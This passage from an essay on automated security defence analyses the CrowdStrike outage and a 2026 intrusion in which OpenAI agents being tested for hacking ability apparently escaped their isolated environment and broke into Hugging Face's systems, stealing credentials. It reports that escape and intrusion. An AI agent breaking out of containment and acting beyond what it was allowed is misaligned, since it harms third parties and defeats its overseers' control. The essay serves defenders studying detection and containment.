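A staged release limits such damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the settings to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. However, the other 99% would have received protection against new attacks an hour later, which matters when intruders move within minutes. CrowdStrike accepted that delay afterwards, introducing staged releases for these updates and giving customers more control over when they arrive.

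The same precaution makes sense for AI agents. A vendor that changes an agent's language model or instructions may change how the agent judges alerts for every customer on the same day. If the new version isolates too many machines, people will notice quickly, as they did with the crashes. But if it wrongly dismisses alerts about real attacks, nobody would see a reason to withdraw it. The first stage of a release would therefore need to check that the agent catches known test attacks, as well as that an hour passes without complaints.

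Attackers can also try to manipulate a defence that acts automatically, so that it cuts off legitimate users or leaves the intruder alone.

### The defence of Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most detailed recent case in which a victim used AI to detect an attack. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, which had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two security teams had a chance to stop them, one at each company:

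| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11 July | The agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
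| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and connects the two events |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the first detection of an intrusion to a language model that the company uses to separate real signals from routine noise in its security data. The company reports that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion.

Hugging Face's longer report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and is less flattering, at least as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Several detection tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been, and the signals were not combined while the attack was under way. The two accounts are compatible if the triage system connected the signals late, or connected them without making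 the result look urgent. In either case, the AI detected something well before the defence stopped the attack.

Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* claims that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days and nobody reacted. Kaspersky sells security products, and Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions no such period. But the weakness Kaspersky describes is common. A SIEM often records a blocked attempt as information only, and a persistent attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

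After a weekend, people decided to cut off the agents' access. According to noze, the agents had administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's internal server clusters by 22:43 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last recorded action was more than 39 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time an alert first reached a person, so the delay may have been in detection, in notifying somebody or in deciding what to do.

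Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that notification was at least part of the problem. The change shortens the wait but leaves the decision with a person.

Automatic containment on Saturday night might have prevented a good deal of the attack. About 5,000 of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered took place on Sunday and Monday, and noze's summary dates the data theft to Monday. By the containment threshold, isolating one compromised server would probably have been worthwhile even on moderate evidence. Cutting off whole clusters is harder to judge, because customers may have been using services that ran on them and Hugging Face has not published how much harm an interruption would have done.

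Once the team acted, it did well. Without knowing who the attacker was, it closed the way in, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the stolen credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that when OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already revoked them. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the breach on its own by then.

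### An outside veto over the defender's tools

Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct what the intruders had done, which it estimated took hours instead of the usual days. This mattered for containment because the team could not be sure it had revoked every stolen credential until it knew which ones the intruders had taken. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after decoding the intruders' traffic. A playbook that revoked only what the simple search found would have recorded success while leaving three-quarters of the stolen secrets usable.

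Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with commercial models hosted by their providers. The providers' safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company.

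In this incident, a third party could stop the software midway, and nobody in the SOC could overrule it. Discussions of shared control usually focus on what the analyst lets the software do. A permission matrix wouldn't reveal this problem, because the analysts had every permission they needed. Hugging Face recommends that, before an incident, companies choose and check a model that can run on their own computers. A SOC could find out whether it needs one by giving its usual model the records of an old attack during an exercise.

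### An alert with an innocent explanation

OpenAI's staff had an earlier chance to intervene. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scanning to a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

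The tool was right, and the responders correctly traced the scanning to agents in a hacking test. Their mistake was to treat the source as a sufficient explanation. The agents were using the network in ways that nobody had authorised, so tracing the scanning to a test didn't show that it was harmless. An analyst at a company makes the same kind of error when she closes an alert because the activity comes from the firm's own scanner, without checking whether somebody else controls the scanner.

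A rule to pause any test after such an alert would have interrupted this one on 27 June. It might also have interrupted many harmless tests, since hacking tests presumably set off security alerts quite often. But pausing a test is far less disruptive than taking a company's main server offline, so weaker evidence would justify it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is much less certain that a pause in June would have prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July and, after the tests resumed, agents got out through a separate flaw.

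### The missing record of AI mistakes

In the Hugging Face case, a language model helped to detect an attack, but no software dismissed the decisive alert or cut off the intruder by itself. There appears to be no comparably detailed public account from 2025 or 2026 of an AI agent in a SOC closing a real attack as harmless or shutting down legitimate work without human approval. The nearest documented example is probably the university agent that recommended isolating a computer because of an image's file name. An analyst stopped that mistake before it did any harm.

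This lack of public reports is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. A company that announces a breach normally describes the stolen data and the people affected, and has little reason to add that its software had closed the alert. The company may not know that it did, particularly if it kept only the final ticket and not the agent's reasoning. Vendors know more because they can see many customers' cases, but disclosing that their products had wrongly dismissed alerts would hurt sales.

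Successes are also poorly documented, because when software isolates a laptop within seconds of an intrusion, the attack ends before anyone learns what the intruder wanted. Vendors publish some of these cases, and their accounts can be true, but outsiders can't check how many similar isolations affected innocent users. Even the SentinelOne case, which has a confirmed attack and an independent witness, lacks totals for correct and mistaken quarantines.

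### What a single case leaves unknown

Publicity can make automatic defence look much worse than it is. Suppose software carries out 1,000 containments in a year and ten are wrong. Half of the wrong ones become public because people complain about outages, but only one in 200 of the right ones does. Readers will then hear of about five of each, and might conclude that the software is wrong half the time when its error rate is 1%. Wrong dismissals make the software look better than it is, because many are never discovered.

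The same selection bias affects the record of human decisions. An analyst who refuses to let software delete an important system file has prevented a small version of the McAfee outage, but nobody will write about it. Counting how often the person or the machine was at fault in famous incidents therefore can't settle which should have more authority.

Hindsight also makes the choices look easier. The Senate staff knew which of Target's alerts mattered when they wrote their report, while the security team had to find them among all the others. To judge whether Target was wrong to keep automatic deletion off, investigators would need to know how many harmless files the tool would have deleted that year and what those deletions would have cost the company, and the staff report doesn't give either figure. Keeping deletion off may have been reasonable, and Target's mistake may have been its choice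 of who should answer the alerts.

First accounts also change as evidence comes in. On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it and was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that investigators later saw no bulk copying of data in the logs they reviewed, but that this doesn't establish that nothing left the network. Because it is uncertain what was lost, estimates of what faster containment would have saved are uncertain too.

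Above all, nobody can observe what would have happened if the other choice had been made. Target's intruders never faced automatic deletion, and nobody knows what Hugging Face's customers would have lost if software had cut off its clusters on Saturday night. A SOC can get part of this comparison by running its software in shadow mode, which records what the software would have done but takes no action. After several months, analysts can compare those records with what they later learned about each case and count the laptops the software would have isolated by mistake. They still won't know how an intruder would have reacted to losing access, because shadow mode doesn't cut off access.
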